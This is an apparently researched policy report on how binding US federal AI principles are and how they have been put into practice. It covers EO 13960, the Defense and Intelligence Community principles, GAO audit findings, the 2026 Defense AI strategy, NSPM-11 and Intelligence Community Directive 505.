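None of the three sets of principles gives someone harmed by an AI system grounds to sue. Section 10(c) of EO 13960 states that the order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government. The Defense and IC principles have no such clause, but they are internal policy and do not create rights either. A veteran whose claim was refused because of a faulty AI tool would have to rely on other law, such as the right to appeal or constitutional due process.

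The order carries the most authority within the government, because the president can direct the heads of agencies and dismiss those who refuse. Its wording is mostly firm. Under section 3, agencies "shall adhere" to the nine principles, though section 2 requires only that they "be guided by" them. Agencies also need only "strive", within existing resources, to carry out their plans for correcting or retiring AI that conflicts with the order.

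The Defense principles rest on a memorandum from Defense Secretary Mark Esper, according to Military Times' *The Pentagon promises to use artificial intelligence for good, not evil* (2020). A secretary's memorandum binds the department's staff, but a later secretary can replace it. In 2023 the department revised its weapons directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, to require that the use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be consistent with the principles. This partly followed the Defense Innovation Board's advice to make the principles formal policy. A directive is harder to overlook than a memorandum, but the department can rewrite it too. In January 2026 a new strategy redefined "Responsible AI" and rejected "utopian idealism", Defense One (2026) reported.

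The IC principles have the weakest wording of the three, since they are "general norms" that agencies "should follow". However, Congress gave them some legal support in December 2022. *Title 50* of the U.S. Code requires the Director of National Intelligence to ensure that the IC's AI policies are consistent with the IC principles and framework "or any successor guidance". The director can therefore weaken the standard by issuing a weaker text. But if the director withdrew the principles without replacing them, the 2020 version would arguably remain the legal standard, a protection that a memorandum alone would not provide.

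Congress kept that provision when it amended the same section three years later. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) also requires the head of each IC agency to track its AI's performance, including safety, fairness and lawfulness.

The 2022 law is still a limited safeguard because its consistency requirement applies to the director's policies, not to each AI system. Congress also ordered inspectors general, who work outside the offices that use the AI, to audit the agencies. But the Justice Department's auditors could not fully judge whether the FBI's efforts matched the IC principles because the FBI had not yet finished its AI policy.

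### "Shall adhere" to the other principles

Because of these exclusions, some federal AI systems fall under none of the three sets of principles. One example is a classified system that helps the Department of Energy maintain nuclear warheads. It is a national security system, so EO 13960 does not apply. The other two sets do not apply by their own terms, because the Energy Department is not part of the Defense Department and only its intelligence office belongs to the IC.

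Section 9(d)(i) of Executive Order 13960 exempts national security systems, but adds that agencies "shall adhere to other applicable guidelines and principles", such as those of the Defense Department and ODNI. This command does not apply to the organizations that wrote those principles, or to most of those that use them, because section 8(b) excludes the Defense Department and the purely intelligence agencies from the whole order.

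The order's command to follow "applicable" guidelines covers agencies under the order that also run national security systems. How much it adds for them depends on what "applicable" means. If a guideline is applicable only where it was written to apply, the Energy Department still has nothing to follow for its warhead system. If the president meant that such agencies should use the most relevant existing set, the department must follow one, but the order doesn't say which. The first interpretation fits the ordinary meaning of the word better, but the second gives the command more of a purpose.

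The command in section 9(d)(i) matters most clearly for the FBI. The order covers the FBI, at least in part, and the IC principles apply to its intelligence work. For that work, section 9(d)(i) makes the IC principles, which are worded as "should", a presidential requirement ("shall"). The FBI would still only have to adhere to general norms, and the order's bar on lawsuits would apply.

### The dispute over separate rules

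Civil liberties groups object to separate and looser rules for national security. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, criticized NSPM-11, the 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in defense and intelligence. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC argues that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights, civil liberties and privacy law. EPIC was writing only about the memorandum, but its concern also applies to the 2020 exclusions, since both leave agencies largely to supervise themselves.

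The government has offered several reasons for treating national security separately. EO 13960 notes that the Defense Department and ODNI already had their own principles. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) adds that "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI while competitors used it with little regard for oversight or civil liberties. It also relies on the chain of command, under which commanders and agency heads remain accountable for respecting the law.

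The concern about bureaucracy has some basis. The Justice Department's auditors warned that changing rules could create a backlog of AI uses awaiting approval by the FBI's ethics council, though they did not report an existing backlog. The existence of other principles is also a fair reason not to impose a third set on a missile or a spy satellite.

These reasons are much less convincing for the Army's promotion tool. Secrecy can't justify excluding the tool, because the order's inventories already omit classified and sensitive uses. The exclusion for national security systems would have protected weapons and intelligence work without also exempting the Defense Department's ordinary office software. NSPM-11 implies that civilian rules can suit some sensitive systems, since it calls for a policy on AI in national security systems that will "maximize consistency" with them, although only "to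 the extent appropriate".

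## What has been done with each set since 2020?

### Executive Order 13960

EO 13960 gave civilian agencies two main jobs. They had to inventory their AI use cases every year, share the list with other agencies within 60 days of finishing it, and publish it, where practicable, within 120 days. They also had to compare the AI already in service with the nine principles. Officials had 120 days to plan how to fix or retire any AI that violated the principles, and another 180 days to try to carry out the plan.

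Most of the visible results come from the inventories. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. The other three reported none. Only five of the 20 inventories were complete, and the rest had missing or wrong entries. GAO also found that, three years after the order, agencies still had no government-wide guidance on acquiring and using AI. The count does not show how many of the uses anyone had checked against the principles, or how many the agencies then changed or retired.

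In a later review of 11 agencies, GAO found that the number of AI uses they listed rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 to 282.

In December 2022, Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act, which requires the inventories by statute for five years. Until about the start of 2028, a president therefore could not end them simply by revoking the order. The act protects the principles less. It tells OMB to "consider" them when it writes guidance on AI, so OMB could leave a principle out after considering it.

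OMB's current guidance is memorandum M-25-21, which replaced a Biden administration memorandum in April 2025. It keeps the yearly inventory and adds detailed duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

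These rules protect a veteran with a disputed claim more than the nine principles do, since they require human oversight and an appeal route if the tool is high-impact. M-25-21 also reaches further than the order because its high-impact rules cover the Defense Department's AI outside national security systems. Those rules probably apply to the Army's promotion tool, though M-25-21 exempts the department from the inventory. However, OMB dropped the earlier memorandum's specific duty to assess AI's effect on equity and fairness.

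Agencies do not always meet even the reporting duty. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, have failed to follow "even the minimal transparency standards" of the Trump administration. The order covers the department, which does publish an inventory, so this problem is separate from the order's exclusions. Neither the order nor the 2022 act sets a penalty for publishing a poor inventory.

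### The Defense principles

The Defense Department built a much larger programme around its principles. In the May 2021 memorandum that applied them to AI "of any scale", Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks set six priorities, or "tenets", for what the department calls Responsible AI. They cover governance, troops' trust in the systems they use, buying and developing AI, writing requirements, work with allies and industry, and training staff. A 2022 plan divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which replaced the JAIC that year, leads the programme, while the military services and defense agencies carry out much of the work and find the staff for it.

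GAO's review *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, is the best public account of the results. CDAO officials told the auditors that the department had reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026. The true number is probably higher because the officials were still collecting information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

In the summer of 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the Defense Department about one AI use each, such as automatic target recognition. EconoTimes and NPR reported some of the replies.

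| Subject | Replies from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Any step taken on the governance tenet | 10 yes |
| Oversight bodies set up, or begun, in guidance | 9 yes |
| Oversight activities set up, or begun, in guidance | 7 yes |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Operational risks identified | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Requirements aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 said none were |

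GAO warned that its ten cases cannot show how common these findings are across the department. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) treats the four replies about requirements as evidence that teams do not always follow the guidelines closely. That is a fair reading, but a team can build a careful system without writing the tenets into its requirements, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said some projects were at an early stage. The three "did not know" replies are more worrying because the "reliable" principle calls for testing throughout a system's life, and these respondents could not say whether anyone would watch the system's outputs once it was in use.

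Czyz also told NPR that the tenets come only from a memo, not a "department instruction", although the department has signalled that staff should apply them.

The auditors found more serious problems in the offices that are supposed to help. The department has had a Responsible AI council since 2021, where the services and agencies can share methods and settle problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's detailed summary of the review, reports that four components had problems during the gap that they thought the council could have eased. The Air Force, for instance, struggled to get examples of good practice from others while it designed its own oversight. The council still has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets, and GAO thinks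 it could stop meeting again.

Staffing has also fallen short. A 2023 memo authorized ten Responsible AI positions at CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials did not expect to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. In August 2025 the department had moved CDAO down a level, and it now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. By April 2026, nearly four years after the plan, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were unfinished.

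Bot Mutiny quotes two survey comments that relate directly to the principles. The Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where some of the riskiest uses are likely to be. The Air Force said companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. That is a problem for the "traceable" principle, under which the department should be able to audit methods and data sources.

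GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The department agreed with both by email but had acted on neither by 22 October, and it did not answer NPR's question about when it would. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations. One of these, according to GAO, is to set a timetable for defining who belongs to the department's AI workforce.

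### The January 2026 strategy

While the programme was short of people, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed its purpose. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" force. Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and told the department to use models free of company policies that limit lawful military uses. CDAO had 90 days to write benchmarks for model objectivity, which would become a main criterion for buying models. The department's acquisition chief had 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. CDAO also had to align all existing AI guidance with the strategy.

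In a speech at SpaceX three days later, Hegseth said the days of "equitable AI" were over and that responsible AI would now mean truthful systems that the department uses securely and within the law. He associated "equitable" with diversity programmes, although the Defense Innovation Board had used the word to mean guarding against unintended bias.

Hegseth did not formally repeal the five principles, and in October GAO still described Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing them. But the principles were meant to add to existing law, and the new definition removes much of that purpose. If responsible use means truthful, secure and lawful use, duties that went further, such as minimizing unintended bias, no longer have an obvious place in the programme.

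The strategy also weakened the procedures around the principles. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes a new Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI delivery, unless a statute imposes it. Because the principles rest on a secretary's memorandum rather than a statute, the board's power, on a literal reading, extends to any review or test that the department adopted only to carry them out.

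The department's main reason is speed. Emil Michael, the under secretary to whom CDAO now reports, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era". Hegseth complained of staffing and committee cycles that take months or years, and argued that moving too slowly is a greater danger to the country than "the impacts of imperfect alignment", as NPR quoted him. He may be right about some of the delays, but the GAO review offers little evidence that Responsible AI staff were slowing work down. It found a council that did not meet and an office with seven empty posts. Four components wanted more coordination.

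The "any lawful use" terms led to the sharpest dispute. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to drop two contractual limits on Claude's use, one on lethal autonomous weapons and the other on mass surveillance within the United States. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. In October 2026 Anthropic asked a full federal appeals court to rehear its challenge to that label.

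The department has a good argument, because a company that can restrict a system in service has some control over military operations, and voters cannot remove its executives. Nguyen and Horowitz, two former officials who worked on AI at the National Security Agency and the Defense Department, discuss the dispute in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen points out, however, that the dispute left open who decides what is lawful: the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress. He wants Congress to write the limits into law. Horowitz asks how the country gains from depriving itself of one of the leading AI companies.

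The ban on ideological "tuning" is hard to assess. Developers adjust every commercial chatbot after its initial training, partly to make its answers more accurate, so the department cannot buy an untuned one. The ban's effect depends on the objectivity benchmarks. A good benchmark could detect some of the skewed outputs the 2020 principle was meant to prevent, but it would not by itself detect a promotion tool that repeats old patterns of discrimination.

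### The IC principles

Much less is public about what the IC has done. Its web page *AI Ethics* lists the 2020 principles and framework alongside newer documents. ODNI had promised further versions of the framework, but no revised version of the principles or the framework seems to be public.

There is also little evidence that agencies apply the principles. The clearest example is still the FBI's AI Ethics Council. GAO's defense survey included two IC members, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but it covered the Defense Department's tenets, not the IC's own principles. The agencies may well do more in secret, which outsiders cannot check.

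ODNI turned the principles into firmer policy with Intelligence Community Directive 505, signed on 17 January 2025. The directive requires every IC agency to protect privacy and civil liberties with safeguards for its AI. These must include, "at a minimum", adherence to the IC's guidance on AI ethics, and ODNI named the 2020 principles and framework "or successor documents" as examples. This requirement is much stronger than the wording "should follow" in the principles, though an agency can adhere to the framework simply by asking the questions it contains.

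Other parts of the directive put particular principles into practice:

- IC staff remain accountable for the "outcomes" of work done with AI, and must be able to challenge or reject what a system recommends.
- Agencies tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for instance with a watermark, unless security prevents it.
- Each agency audits its AI periodically and has a procedure for reporting misuse, with anonymous complaints where appropriate.
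- A chief AI officer in each agency oversees every system until its removal from use, which partly makes up for the missing shut-off principle.
- A central registry records the IC's AI models, and ODNI's civil liberties officer reports to the Director of National Intelligence at least once a year.

All this is internal. Agencies also keep an inventory of AI uses that fall under special restrictions, but they report it to the IC's chief AI officer, not to the public. Most of the directive does not apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified, or to a parent department's AI if nobody uses it for intelligence or hosts it on IC networks.

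The directive remained in force when the administration changed three days after it was signed. ODNI amended it to reflect President Trump's orders against diversity programmes and removed the role of the IC's diversity chief, but kept the reference to the 2020 principles and the duty to look for unintended bias. The Federation of American Scientists, which keeps a public collection of intelligence directives, still listed it in July 2026.

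### From National Security Memorandum-25 to NSPM-11

Much of Directive 505 depends on National Security Memorandum-25 (NSM-25), which President Joe Biden issued in October 2024 and Trump has since withdrawn. A companion framework for AI in national security systems prohibited some uses, including any that would take humans out of decisions on launching nuclear weapons, and set minimum practices, such as testing and risk assessment, for other high-impact uses. It was the first government-wide attempt to give defense and intelligence agencies detailed rules like those OMB had written for civilian agencies. ODNI adopted these restrictions and practices in Directive 505 as the minimum for the IC, although agencies could waive the practices if they reported the waiver within three days.

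NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which clearly includes the companion framework. The status of Directive 505 is less clear, because ODNI wrote it partly to advance NSM-25 but based its authority on statutes and an older executive order. The better reading is probably that the directive stands but its references to NSM-25 no longer have any effect. On that reading, the requirement to adhere to the 2020 principles remains in force, because it does not depend on NSM-25.

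The new memorandum names neither the IC principles nor the Defense principles. Its four headings are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. It goes further than the IC's 2020 text in requiring AI to be "controllable", which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It is narrower on bias and privacy. It forbids "ideological bias" but does not mention accidental bias, and its privacy language refers to "American citizens", whereas the IC's existing rules also protect permanent residents.

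NSPM-11 also supports Hegseth's position on contracts. It requires that no company be able to disable or materially change a system the military or the IC depends on unless the government knows and approves. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to give soldiers and intelligence officers the best AI while ensuring its responsible use. Horowitz sees "more continuity than change" from Biden's policy, since both make human commanders accountable. But he doubts whether this White House will carry out the accountability provisions, given its view of its own powers.

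NSPM-11 left the detailed rules to a later policy on AI in national security systems. It gave OMB and the interagency Committee on National Security Systems 90 days to issue that policy, which was to be as consistent with M-25-21 as they considered appropriate. A policy that matched M-25-21 closely would extend impact assessments and human oversight to classified systems. M-25-21's right of appeal would be much harder to apply, since people seldom know that an intelligence agency's AI has singled them out. Once the policy is issued, the Defense Department and the IC agencies must update all their relevant guidance, which could include both sets of 2020 principles.

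The policy was due on 3 September 2026 but does not appear to have been public by late October. The agencies may have issued it without publishing it, or missed the deadline. Trump was still reorganizing the committee in June (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who could replace the IC principles, now also leads a White House task force that has 120 days from October to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).
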